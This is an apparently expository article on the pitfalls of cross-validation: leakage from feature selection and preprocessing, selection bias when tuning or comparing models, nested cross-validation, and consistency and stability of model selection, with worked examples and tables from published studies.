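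An analyst with enough compute for 50 model fits could repeat ten-fold cross-validation five times or run it once with 50 folds. O'Connell and Speiser favour the single run if their conditions hold, as well as a further condition on how pairs of observations interact. This advice does not apply to AUCs averaged across folds, which use fewer pairs of positive and negative cases as the folds get smaller, or to classifiers whose predictions can change because of one or two cases.

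The spread of repeated estimates measures only split noise, so it cannot serve as an error bar for performance on new data.

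## What happens when the test folds also help to build the model?

The proof that cross-validation is right on average assumes that each test case is a fresh draw that had no influence on the model. Leakage breaks this assumption and usually makes the score too good. Adding folds or repeatedly reshuffling the data will not reveal the problem, because every split has the same fault.

Information can leak when an analyst chooses features using the full dataset, preprocesses the data before splitting it, or reports the best score among many candidates. It can also leak when related observations, such as two scans of one patient, are in different folds, because the folds are then not independent.

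### Choosing features before splitting

Suppose a dataset has 50 cases, 25 in class A and 25 in class B, and 5,000 standard normal features that are unrelated to the class, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%. An analyst picks the 100 features whose averages differ most between the classes, then cross-validates a classifier that uses only those 100. For each case, the classifier adds the values of the features that had a higher average for class A in the training folds, subtracts the values of those that had a higher average for class B, and predicts A if the total is positive.

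1. For a noise feature, the difference between the two class averages has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/25+1/25}\approx0.28$.
2. The 100 chosen features are the most extreme 2% of 5,000. Their differences average about 2.67 standard deviations, or 0.75, in absolute value.
3. On each chosen feature, a case therefore lies about 0.38 towards its own class's side, on average. This is as true of the test cases as of the training cases, because the analyst used all 50 to choose the features.
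4. Over 100 features these shifts add up to about 38, while the random variation in the total has a standard deviation of about 10. A test case ends up on the wrong side less than once in 10,000 times.

Cross-validation thus gives an error rate of almost 0% for a classifier that does no better than chance. If the analyst instead selects the features again for each fold, using only the training cases, a test case's values on those features average zero and the expected error is 50%.

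This mistake was common in early research on gene expression, where a study might measure thousands of genes in fewer than a hundred tissue samples. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) re-analysed two well-known datasets in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*. One covered 2,000 genes in 62 colon samples (40 tumours and 22 normal tissues), and the other covered 7,129 genes in 72 samples of two types of leukaemia. Other researchers had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify the samples with few errors or none.

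Ambroise and McLachlan compared leave-one-out error calculated during gene selection with ten-fold cross-validation that repeated the selection in every fold. They selected genes in two ways. One method added genes one at a time to a linear discriminant rule. The other started with all the genes in a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin, and repeatedly dropped those with the least weight. They also ran the second method on 20 copies of the colon data with randomly shuffled labels, so that no gene could carry any information about the labels.

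| Data and method | Error with selection outside the folds | Error with selection inside the folds |
|---|---|---|
| Colon, linear discriminant | 6.5% (3 genes) | about 15% (more than 7 genes) |
| Leukaemia, linear discriminant | 0% (3 genes) | about 5% |
| Colon with shuffled labels, 8 genes | about 10% | 40–45% |
| Colon with shuffled labels, 128 genes | close to 0% | 40–45% |

The corrected error on shuffled labels is below 50% because the classes are unequal. Guessing "tumour" at random for 40 of every 62 samples would give an error of 46%.

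The real datasets did contain a signal, so the correction made the published results less impressive but did not refute them. The size of the bias also depended on a few difficult cases. Six of the colon samples had doubtful labels, and when Ambroise and McLachlan removed them, the estimated bias almost disappeared. They point out that this is expected, because any procedure will make few errors on a dataset without its hard cases.

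A separate test set does not prevent the error estimate from being too low if its samples were also used in the selection. One earlier group chose three genes using all the colon samples, then averaged the test error over 200 random splits into training and test data. Their figure of 10.7% was still too low because they had used every test sample to choose the genes.

Analysts can make the same mistake when they use cross-validation itself to choose features. Rao, Fung and Rosales (2008), in *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation*, generated 100 cases with random labels and chose four features one at a time, adding whichever gave the lowest leave-one-out error. With 8 candidate features, the final leave-one-out accuracy averaged 59%. With 128 it averaged 71%, although the model still used only four. Limiting the number of features in the model therefore gives little protection when there are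 many candidates.

Rao and his colleagues had met this problem in their work on software that detects colon polyps in scans. Their first classifier found 94% of polyps in leave-one-out tests and did almost as well on newly collected data. They then added 20 candidate features with less medical justification and repeated the feature selection. The leave-one-out detection rate rose to 100% with a similar number of false alarms, but performance on test data was significantly worse.

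### Preprocessing that ignores the labels

Many analysts rescale features, drop those that hardly vary, or merge rare categories before splitting the data. These steps do not use the labels, so they seem harmless. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, warns against selecting features by their relation to the labels before splitting. But it adds that "initial unsupervised screening steps can be done before samples are left out".

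Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that this advice is not always safe. Test cases that helped to determine the preprocessing differ from new cases, which played no part in it, and as a result cross-validation can either overestimate or underestimate the model's error.

Merging rare categories can make the estimate too low. Suppose the category a case belongs to fully determines its response. There are 20 equally common categories, and their effects have mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst has 21 cases and labels a category "rare" if it appears fewer than twice among them. The model predicts 0 for rare categories and the category's training average for the others, so it is exactly right whenever the category is not rare.

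- **A held-out case** already counts as one appearance of its own category. The category is rare only if none of the other 20 cases belongs to it, which has probability $(19/20)^{20}\approx0.36$.
- **A new case** was not part of the count. Its category is rare if at most one of the 21 cases belongs to it, which has probability $(19/20)^{21}+21\cdot\frac1{20}\,(19/20)^{20}\approx0.72$.

The expected squared error is 0.36 in leave-one-out cross-validation but 0.72 on new data. When Moscovich and Rosset added noise and set a higher threshold for rarity, the bias was positive or negative depending on the noise level and the size of the test set.

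Keeping only the features with the highest variance had the opposite effect in their simulations, making the cross-validation error too high. When the analyst computes the variances on the full dataset, the chosen features tend to be those on which the test cases have extreme values. An extreme value magnifies any mistake in the fitted coefficient. If a coefficient is off by 0.5, a feature value of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared error and a value of 2 adds 1. In a simplified version with a single chosen feature and no noise, the bias approaches $p/n$ as the number of features $p$ grows and the number of training cases $n$ stays fixed, so the bias has no upper limit.

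In all three of Moscovich and Rosset's realistic examples (the third was rescaling before a sparse regression), the bias vanished as the number of cases grew with everything else fixed. It was also negligible when the preprocessing hardly depended on the sample. In raw data on superconductors, for example, random subsets of 20 materials gave the same ten highest-variance features in 995 of 1,000 trials. The bias need not vanish for every procedure, though. In their artificial example, a transformation leaves every case in the dataset unchanged and maps all other cases to a single point. Cross-validation reveals no problem, but the model is useless on new data however large the dataset is.

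The danger is therefore greatest in small datasets with many features. When Moscovich and Rosset used incorrectly rescaled data to tune a sparse regression, the chosen models were only slightly worse on average. But the correct procedure takes little extra work. The analyst calculates the averages, scales and categories from the training folds and applies them unchanged to the test fold. Common software packages can do this automatically.

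### The best of many scores

Even if each candidate model is tested only on data that played no part in building it, leakage can occur when the analyst compares the results. Suppose an analyst tests 50 classifiers on the same 100 cases, half from each class. All 50 guess at random, and the analyst reports the accuracy of the best one.

1. Each accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/100}=0.05$, or 5 percentage points.
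2. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean.
3. If the classifiers' scores are independent, the expected best accuracy is therefore $0.50+2.25\times0.05\approx0.61$.

A single guessing classifier scores 60% or more with probability 0.028. The probability that at least one of 50 does is $1-(1-0.028)^{50}\approx0.76$. Each score on its own is a fair estimate of accuracy, but the winning score is not, because the analyst used the test cases to pick the winner.

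The excess shrinks as the test set grows. With 10,000 cases, the expected best accuracy would be about 51.1%. It also shrinks if the candidates make similar predictions, because chance then raises or lowers their scores together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the excess is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times as large. For $\rho=0.9$, the expected best accuracy of 50 classifiers on 100 cases falls from 61% to about 54%.

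Rao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on real fitting methods. They generated 100 cases with random labels and produced up to a million variants of ridge regression, each using a random choice of features. An algebraic shortcut gave each variant's leave-one-out accuracy without refitting. The table compares the best variant's accuracy with the result for independent guessing classifiers.

| Number of candidates | Expected best of independent guesses | Best leave-one-out accuracy |
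|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 61.9% |
| 100 | 62% | 69.0% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 74.8% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 79.6% |
| 100,000 | 72% | 83.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 74% | 85.6% |

The first four experimental figures are averages over 500 runs, but the figure for 100,000 candidates comes from ten runs and the last from a single run. The experimental figures are close to what independent scores would give if their standard deviation were about 7.6 percentage points rather than 5. This fits the earlier majority-rule finding that leave-one-out scores can vary much more than scores on fresh cases when the labels are random.

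On five real datasets, Rao and colleagues chose the best of 2,000 candidates using half the data and tested it on the other half. The winner's cross-validation error was 3.5 to 13 percentage points lower than its error on the test half. The largest gap came from the smallest dataset, which had 110 cases. With only 100 candidates, the gaps were still 3 to 10 points, so a misleading score does not require a huge search.

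### Tuning a single method

Most fitting methods have settings that the analyst must choose, such as the number of neighbours or the strength of a penalty. Trying several values and reporting the lowest cross-validation error is also a search over candidates.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias in at least 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 20 cases per class and 6,000 features unrelated to the class. They tested two classifiers. One, shrunken centroids, pulls the class averages towards each other, then assigns each case to the class with the nearest average. They tuned the amount of shrinkage by ten-fold cross-validation. The other was a support vector machine with two settings, which they tuned by leave-one-out cross-validation. They chose its three features afresh each time they left out a case, to avoid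 the first kind of leakage.

The lowest cross-validation error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine, while the true error was 50% for both. For each method, the error was underestimated by more than 20 points in over a fifth of the datasets. An error rate measured on 40 independent test cases has a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so the average bias of 12.2 points for shrunken centroids is about what we would expect from choosing the best of ten classifiers that guess independently.

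The bias is much smaller in more typical applications. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied a classifier with two settings on 13 standard datasets, most with a few hundred training cases. They compared ten-fold error rates after tuning once on all the data with error rates after tuning separately within each fold. Tuning on all the data gave a lower error on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant on 11 of them. Four of the results were:

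| Dataset | Error, tuned on all the data | Error, tuned within each fold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 26.28% | 27.47% | 1.19 |
| Thyroid disease | 3.74% | 4.28% | 0.54 |
| Titanic survival | 22.17% | 22.49% | 0.32 |
| Twonorm (simulated) | 2.48% | 2.50% | 0.02 |

A difference of one percentage point would rarely change a decision about whether to use a model, but it can easily change a ranking of methods. When Cawley and Talbot tested three classifiers on the breast cancer data with proper tuning, the best and worst differed by only 0.22 points.

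Cawley and Talbot also found that the bias favours some methods over others. In many published comparisons on these datasets, researchers had taken a shortcut, tuning on the first five of 100 random splits and applying the median settings to all 100. One classifier tuned this way appeared significantly better than two others that they had tuned properly, although the three performed about equally well when all were tuned properly. For five of the datasets, the shortcut helped that classifier significantly more than it helped one of its rivals.

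Reuse of test cases only partly explains why the shortcut's error rates were too low. They were still too low in a simulation where no training case appeared in a test set. The median of five sets of settings is less noisy than any one of them, so the shortcut measured the error of a better-tuned model than a user with a single dataset could expect to obtain.

### Nested cross-validation for tuning

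The remedy is to treat tuning as part of fitting and cross-validate the two together. Nested cross-validation for tuning does this with an inner loop that chooses the settings and an outer loop that only scores the result. This differs from the nested cross-validation that Bates and colleagues use to construct intervals.

1. Cut the data into outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining data for every candidate setting. These are the inner folds.
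3. Choose the setting with the lowest inner error, and use it to fit a model to all the data outside the outer fold.
4. Test this model on the outer fold.
5. Repeat for every outer fold and average the test errors. This average is the reported estimate.
6. To obtain the final model, repeat steps 2 and 3 on the full dataset.

Any feature selection or preprocessing must also happen inside the loops, using only the training data at each stage. The proof of unbiasedness then applies again, with "tune and fit" as the fitting method, because the data outside an outer fold determine both the chosen setting and the fitted model.

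Nested cross-validation estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including tuning, rather than that of any particular setting. Tuning often selects different settings in different outer folds, and none of these has to match the final model's. As in ordinary cross-validation, the models tested on the outer folds are also trained on less data than the final model.

The main drawback of nested cross-validation is the computing time. With 100 candidate settings and five folds in each loop, each outer fold requires 501 fits, so the five outer folds require 2,505. Tuning and fitting the final model takes another 501. The full procedure therefore takes six times as long as tuning alone, or 11 times as long with ten folds in each loop.

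Varma and Simon found that nesting removed most of the bias in their simulations. For the support vector machine, on data where ten of the features differed between the classes, the nested estimate averaged 35.3% and the true error 32.0%. For shrunken centroids on pure noise, the nested estimate averaged 54.2%, while the true error was 50%. Varma and Simon attribute both gaps to the smaller training sets, but this cannot explain the second, because on pure noise the true error is 50% at any training size. The more likely cause is that they used leave-one-out for the outer loop. Each class had 20 cases, so removing one left 19 in its own class. An average of 19 cases is slightly noisier than an average of 20, so the removed case tends to lie a little further from its own class's average than from the other's.

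Nested cross-validation accounts only for choices made inside the inner loop. An analyst who computes nested scores for ten algorithms and reports the lowest error is again reporting the best of ten scores. The same problem arises when someone looks at the nested score, changes the features and runs the procedure again. The inner loop has to select the algorithm for the nested score to account for that choice.

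### When nesting is unnecessary

Cawley later helped to show that the extra loop often makes little difference to the choice of algorithm. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared nested cross-validation with what they call flat cross-validation, which uses the same folds to tune each algorithm and to compare the tuned algorithms. Flat cross-validation inflates the scores, but if it inflates them all by about the same amount, the ranking of the algorithms does not change.

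They split each of 115 real two-class datasets in half six times. They selected an algorithm by each procedure on one half, with five folds in each loop, and measured the accuracy of the selected algorithms on the other half.

| Candidates | Same choice, all datasets | Same choice, at least 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong algorithms | 71% | 80% |
| Twelve algorithms | 62% | 71% |

For each dataset, Wainer and Cawley compared the difference in accuracy between the two selected algorithms with the typical error of the nested estimate. The difference was significantly smaller than the error, by an average of 0.4 percentage points, and they conclude that the difference has no practical importance.

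This test is somewhat lenient because gains and losses could cancel out over a dataset's six splits, whereas the errors used as the yardstick were absolute values and could not. But Wainer and Cawley also compared the results split by split, which avoids this problem, and the differences were still smaller than the yardstick.

They restrict their conclusion to algorithms with few settings. The algorithms they tested had one to three, and they are less confident about methods with many settings, such as deep networks, because a larger search is more likely to produce a high score by chance. They also say the result does not apply to researchers who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. On average, gradient boosting ranked first by flat score but third by nested score, behind random forests and a support vector machine. It had one more setting than either of them, which may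 have inflated its flat scores. Because the flat score is still too optimistic, it should not be reported as the model's performance.

### Reused test sets in competitions

The best-of-many calculation suggests that a popular test set should become useless after thousands of people have tuned their models to it. Machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle provide a natural experiment. Participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on one hidden set of cases, but the final ranking depends on a second hidden set that the organisers use only once. If participants had merely adapted to the first set, their scores would be lower on the second.

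Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests, which were held over several years and covered many kinds of data and scoring rules. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

The result is compatible with the calculation if the test sets were large and the submissions were similar. If 1,000 entrants made independent guesses on 10,000 balanced cases, the best would score only about 1.6 points above 50%. If their scores had a correlation of 0.9, the best would be about 0.5 points above. In a real contest, entrants also differ in skill, so luck explains only part of the winner's lead.

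However, entrants use earlier scores to choose their submissions. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, distinguish selection-based overfitting from adaptive overfitting. The best-of-many calculation covers only selection among candidates fixed in advance. A search that uses past scores to decide what to try next could adapt to the test cases more quickly. The Kaggle results suggest this did little harm in practice.

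Kaggle competitions are weaker evidence about cross-validation on small datasets. Entrants see only a score, not the hidden labels, so they cannot use those labels to select features. An analyst with 40 patients and 6,000 gene measurements has all the labels and far fewer test cases.

### How common is leakage?

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews by researchers who found leakage in their own fields. The reviews cover 17 fields and identify 329 affected papers. The 329 papers are a count of known cases, not a rate, because the total depends on which fields researchers had checked and how thoroughly.

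In a smaller survey, Moscovich and Rosset examined the 20 papers with cross-validated predictions that appeared in *Science* over a year and a half. Seven of them had one type of leakage, because they preprocessed the full dataset, without using the labels, before cross-validation. Moscovich and Rosset did not establish how much this affected the results, and the effect may have been negligible in large datasets.

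Kapoor and Narayanan also examined civil war prediction in detail. Political scientists had begun to use random forests and similar methods for this, and several papers reported that these were almost perfectly accurate and far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan searched the literature and found twelve papers that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared their complete code and data.

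Four of the twelve contained leakage, the same four that had claimed a clear advantage for the complex methods. In one, the analysts had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so information could pass between the two. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex methods did not predict civil war substantively better than logistic regression.

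## Does the lowest cross-validation error point to the right model?

Even without any leakage, the model with the lowest cross-validation error may be the wrong one, depending on what it is for. A biologist may want to know which genes affect a disease, while a hospital may only want accurate predictions. Arlot and Celisse call the first goal identification and the second estimation.

The two goals can conflict because a model with a useless variable may still predict well. With plenty of data, the variable's fitted coefficient is close to zero, so it does little harm. A selection rule can therefore choose models that predict almost as well as possible without ever converging on the true set of variables. Statisticians call a rule consistent for selection if its probability of choosing the best candidate approaches 1 as the sample grows.

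### One useless parameter

Yang (2007), in *Consistency of cross validation for comparing regression procedures*, analyses a choice between two simple models by leave-one-out cross-validation. The responses $Y_i$ are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and there are no predictors. Model 1 predicts 0 for every case, while model 2 predicts the average of the training responses. If $\mu$ is 0, model 2 has one useless parameter.

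1. Let $\bar Y$ be the average response and $S=\sum_i(Y_i-\bar Y)^2$. Model 1's squared errors add up to $\sum_i Y_i^2=S+n\bar Y^2$.
2. Model 2 predicts each response by the average of the others. Each response is $n/(n-1)$ times as far from that average as from $\bar Y$, so model 2's squared errors add up to $\left(\frac{n}{n-1}\right)^2S$.
3. Model 2 therefore wins if
$$n\bar Y^2>\frac{2n-1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{S}{n-1}$$
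4. In a large sample, the first factor on the right is close to 2 and the second, the sample variance, is close to $\sigma^2$. Model 2 wins if $n\bar Y^2/\sigma^2>2$.
5. When $\mu=0$, $\sqrt n\,\bar Y/\sigma$ has a standard normal distribution, so its square has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It exceeds 2 with probability 0.157.

Leave-one-out thus keeps the useless parameter about 16% of the time, whether there are a thousand observations or a million. If $\mu$ is not 0, leave-one-out does not wrongly drop it in large samples, because $n\bar Y^2$ grows with $n$ and eventually passes any fixed threshold.

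The problem gets worse with more candidates. With 20 useless, uncorrelated predictors and a large sample, using leave-one-out to choose among all subsets would keep about three of the predictors on average, and at least one with probability 97%. As Yang notes, leave-one-out in linear regression is equivalent in large samples to the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises each extra parameter. Both are inconsistent for selection.

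The harm to prediction is small. In the one-parameter example, leave-one-out selection raises the average squared error by about $0.57\sigma^2/n$. With 100 observations and $\sigma^2=1$, the error is 1.006 instead of 1.

### Why the held-out share has to grow

Holding out more data makes it harder for the useless parameter to survive. If each model trains on only $n_1$ observations, estimating the mean adds $\sigma^2/n_1$ to the expected error on a test case, so model 2 pays more for its parameter. Yang's algebra, averaged over every possible split with $n_1$ training observations, gives the large-sample condition

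$$\frac{n\bar Y^2}{\sigma^2}>1+\frac{n}{n_1}$$

The table gives the probability of choosing model 2 when its parameter is useless and when there is a small real effect of $\mu=2\sigma/\sqrt n$, which is $0.2\sigma$ with 100 observations.

| Share held out | Threshold | Keeps a useless parameter | Keeps the small real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | 2 | 16% | 72% |
| 10% | 2.11 | 15% | 71% |
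| 50% | 3 | 8% | 61% |
| 80% | 6 | 1.4% | 33% |
| 90% | 11 | 0.1% | 9% |

The third column does not reach zero for any fixed share. Yang proved that selection is consistent in this example only if $n_1$ grows without limit while $n_1/n$ shrinks to zero, so that nearly the whole sample is eventually held out. Jun Shao had found the same requirement for linear regression in 1993.

Leaving out the small effect adds $4\sigma^2/n$ to the prediction error, while estimating it adds only $\sigma^2/n$, so model 2 predicts better. But an analyst who holds out 90% of the data to avoid useless parameters would reject it 91% of the time, as the last column shows.

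Ordinary k-fold cross-validation does slightly worse than the table suggests, because it uses only one partition of the data. The threshold is the same, but it multiplies a variance estimated from only $k$ fold averages. In this example, cross-validation keeps the useless parameter 18% of the time with ten folds, 21% with five and 33% with two, at every sample size. *The restricted consistency property of leave-$n_v$-out cross-validation for high-dimensional variable selection* (2013) extends Shao's approach to problems where the number of candidate models grows with the sample size. It also concludes that the tenth of the data that ten-fold cross-validation holds out is too small for identifying variables, and recommends training on a small share that is still large enough to estimate the coefficients accurately.

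### Methods that learn more slowly

Shao's requirement applies when the competing models are correct and have a fixed number of parameters. Yang showed that the requirement is much weaker for flexible methods such as smoothing splines, which converge more slowly.

Suppose that, after training on $n_1$ observations, the predictions of the less accurate method differ from the true regression function by $r$ in root-mean-square terms. If the other method is better by at least a constant factor, the two risks differ by an amount of order $r^2$. The difference between their losses on a single test case has a random part of order $r$, so averaging over $n_2$ test cases leaves noise of order $r/\sqrt{n_2}$. The better method wins reliably if $r^2$ is much larger than this noise, or equivalently if

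$$\sqrt{n_2}\;r\to\infty$$

This is the main condition in Yang's theorem, which also limits how extreme the prediction errors can be.

- **Both methods have a fixed number of parameters.** Then $r$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n_1}$, and the condition becomes $n_2/n_1\to\infty$, as Shao found.
- **At least one method converges more slowly.** Any fixed split, such as half and half, is enough. If $r$ is of order $n_1^{-1/4}$, the held-out share can even shrink towards zero. Yang gives the example of holding out $\sqrt n\log n$ observations, which is about 9% of 10,000 and 1.4% of a million.

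Yang proved this for a single split and for a vote over many splits. He conjectured that the usual practice of averaging the errors over splits is consistent under the same conditions.

His simulations compared a straight line, a quadratic curve and a smoothing spline on 100 to 1,600 observations. When the true relationship was a straight line, more data did not improve the selection at any fixed split, because the quadratic was also correct and had just one unnecessary parameter. When it was slightly curved, the success rate tended to rise with the sample size. When it had a sharp dip that only the spline could follow, holding out 10% of the data was enough to find the best method easily.

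### Shared noise cancels

A comparison between two models can be much more precise than either score. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, explains this by splitting up the squared error. Let $g(X)$ be the best possible prediction and $\varepsilon=Y-g(X)$ the noise in the response. The loss of a fold model $\hat f$ on a test case is

$$(Y-\hat f(X))^2=\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\,(g(X)-\hat f(X))+(g(X)-\hat f(X))^2$$

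The first term causes most of the randomness in the cross-validation score, but it is the same for every model, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one model's score from another's. The last term is the model's excess error, which the analyst wants to compare across models. The middle term averages to zero.

Suppose the noise is normal with variance 1, there are 1,600 test cases, and two models have excess errors of 0.02 and 0.04. Each model's score has a standard deviation of about 0.036, which is larger than the 0.02 difference between the models. If an analyst scored them on separate datasets, the better model would have the lower score only about 65% of the time. On the same test cases, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.012, and the better model has the lower score about 95% of the time. These last two figures assume that the two models' prediction errors are unrelated.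 If the models tend to err in the same direction, the comparison is even more precise.

Wager tested the idea on 1,000 simulated datasets with 1,600 observations and ten features. Random forests were noticeably more accurate than gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of small trees that each correct the previous ones. The two methods' cross-validation scores had almost the same distribution across datasets, so it was hard to tell from a single score which method had produced it. Within each dataset, though, the two scores rose and fell together, and the forest consistently had the lower cross-validation error.

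Wager's theorem covers methods whose root-mean-square error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ but more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$. For these, cross-validation picks the better of two methods with probability approaching 1 if one converges faster or is better by a constant factor. Wager also describes cross-validation as asymptotically uninformative about the risk of any one model, since the error of the best possible predictor would be a closer estimate. But nobody knows that error in practice, so the result is no reason to ignore the cross-validation score.

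The cancellation does not make cross-validation reliable for choosing between two correct models with a fixed number of parameters. Their excess errors are of order $1/n$, and so is the noise left over from the middle term. Both shrink at the same rate as $n$ grows, so the chance of a wrong choice stays the same. *Black-Box Model Confidence Sets Using Cross-Validation with High-Dimensional Gaussian Comparison* (2022) treats such failures as a "winner's curse", in which a model gets the lowest score because its random error was favourable.

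### Two stable models with an unstable comparison

Removing the shared noise can make error bars unreliable. The difference between two similar models' losses varies so little from case to case that even slight instability in the fitted models can outweigh that variation. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, proved that a comparison can be unstable in this sense even when each model is stable by itself. In their simulations of such comparisons, the usual confidence interval for the difference in error failed, although the same type of interval worked for each model separately.

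Let $h(Z_0,\mathbf Z)$ be either the loss on a new case $Z_0$ after training on $n$ observations $\mathbf Z$, or the difference between two models' losses. Their condition involves two quantities.

- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $h$ from one new case to another, after averaging over training sets.
- $\gamma$ is the mean squared change in $h$ when a fresh draw replaces one training observation, not counting any change in the model's overall risk.

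The relative stability of a model or comparison is

$$r=\frac{n\gamma}{\sigma^2}$$

If $r$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, the usual interval for the average error of the fold models is valid in large samples. For a single model with noisy responses, $\sigma^2$ normally converges to a positive value, so $\gamma$ only needs to shrink faster than $1/n$. When the two models being compared become increasingly similar, $\sigma^2$ also shrinks to zero, so $\gamma$ has to shrink faster still.

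Bayle and colleagues studied the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets some of them to zero. They compared two Lasso fits with penalties $\lambda$ and $\lambda+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a constant and $\lambda$ grows no faster than $\sqrt n$. They assumed independent, normally distributed features and a linear true relationship with at least one coefficient equal to zero. Under these favourable conditions, $r$ shrinks to zero for each fit, but it grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$ for the comparison between them.

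The reason is easiest to see in soft-thresholding, a close relative of the Lasso. It moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/n$, and sets any coefficient already within $\lambda/n$ of zero to exactly zero. The rough argument below assumes $\lambda$ is of order $\sqrt n$, as were the penalties that cross-validation selected in their simulations.

1. For a variable that matters, the two fitted coefficients almost always differ by exactly $\delta/n$. With $s$ such variables and noise variance $\tau^2$, this makes $\sigma^2$ about $4\tau^2s\delta^2/n^2$.
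2. For a variable that does not matter, the least-squares coefficient is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, the same size as the threshold $\lambda/n$. Usually both fits set the coefficient to zero, or both keep it and differ by $\delta/n$.
3. Replacing one observation moves the least-squares coefficient by an amount of order $1/n$. This is enough to switch it from one case to the other only if it was already within about $1/n$ of the threshold, which has probability of order $(1/n)/(1/\sqrt n)=1/\sqrt n$.
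4. A switch changes the difference between the two fits by an amount of order $1/n$. The mean squared change $\gamma$ is therefore of order $n^{-2}\times n^{-1/2}$.
5. Hence $r=n\gamma/\sigma^2$ is of order $n\times n^{-5/2}/n^{-2}=\sqrt n$.

Bayle and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation on simulated data with 100 to 100,000 observations and ten variables, six of them useless, setting $\lambda=\sqrt n$ and $\delta=1$. The measured $r$ for soft-thresholding followed the predicted rates, falling like $1/n$ for a single model and rising like $\sqrt n$ for the comparison. The estimated standard error for the difference was too small, even with more data, so the intervals covered the true difference too rarely. The intervals for a single fit were accurate. The same happened when an inner cross-validation chose the Lasso penalty.

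The failure does not occur in every comparison. In the simulations, comparisons of two ridge regressions were relatively stable because ridge regression has no threshold at which a coefficient drops to zero. Soft-thresholding comparisons were also stable when all ten variables mattered. Bayle and colleagues expect similar problems with other algorithms but have not shown them. They also do not settle whether relative instability always makes the intervals invalid.

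In their example, the choice of model hardly matters. With 900 training observations and $\delta=1$, the two soft-thresholding fits differ by at most 1/900 in any coefficient, and their predictions are nearly identical. But a researcher could mistakenly report the tiny improvement as statistically established.

A safe alternative is to compute a 97.5% interval for each model and subtract the opposite ends, which gives an interval for the difference with at least 95% coverage in large samples. If the error rates are $0.20\pm0.03$ and $0.18\pm0.03$, the difference is $0.02\pm0.06$. This method requires only that each interval is valid by itself. But it ignores the correlation between the scores, so it loses the precision expected from Wager's argument.

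### A ranking that changes after refitting

The cross-validation ranking of candidate models can change when the analyst refits them on all the data, if one benefits more than another from the extra observations. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction* (Jain, Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) constructs an example in which ten-fold cross-validation almost always chooses the wrong model.

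An analyst is choosing when to stop gradient descent, which fits a model by repeatedly adjusting its coefficients in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. The response has a variance of 1 and is a linear function of $p$ independent normal features, with no noise. The analyst starts with all coefficients at zero and takes either no steps or one step of size $\eta=39/40$.

With no steps, the model predicts 0 and its squared error is 1. The single step moves the coefficients to about $\eta$ times their true values, but chance correlations between the features also add an error of about $\eta^2/n$ for each of the $p$ features. For large $n$ and $p$, the squared error after one step is therefore

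$$(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2\,\frac pn$$

Jain and colleagues set the number of observations approximately equal to the number of features, so the model trained in each fold has only about 0.9 observations per feature.

| Models | Observations per feature | Error with no step | Error after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold models | 0.9 | 1.000 | 1.057 |
| Final model | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.951 |

Cross-validation ranks the fold models correctly and favours taking no step. An analyst who therefore skips the step gets an error of 1 instead of 0.951, and this gap of 39/800 does not shrink as $n$ and $p$ grow together. The step starts to help at about 0.951 observations per feature, so cross-validation would need at least 21 folds to select it.

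Jain and colleagues chose the step size so that the ranking would change between 90% and 100% of the data, so the example shows only that such reversals are possible. Their simulations with neural networks suggest a smaller increase in error from relying on cross-validation. With 2,048 features and about as many observations for each network, stopping where ten-fold cross-validation indicated gave an average error 0.0082 above the best available. When training error determined the stopping point, the gap was about 0.59.

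The proposed method trains on all the data, estimates how much each observation influenced its own prediction, and removes that influence before computing the error. It reduced the excess to 0.0025. The supporting theorem requires normally distributed features and networks of a fixed size.

### When a shortcut replaces leave-one-out

Leave-one-out avoids most of this mismatch but can require thousands of fits. Generalised cross-validation, a popular approximation from the 1970s, needs only one. It applies when the predictions are a matrix $H$ times the responses. The diagonal entries of $H$ are the leverages, and generalised cross-validation uses their average, $\operatorname{tr}(H)/n$, to correct the training error:

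$$\mathrm{GCV}=\frac{\text{training error}}{(1-\operatorname{tr}(H)/n)^2}$$

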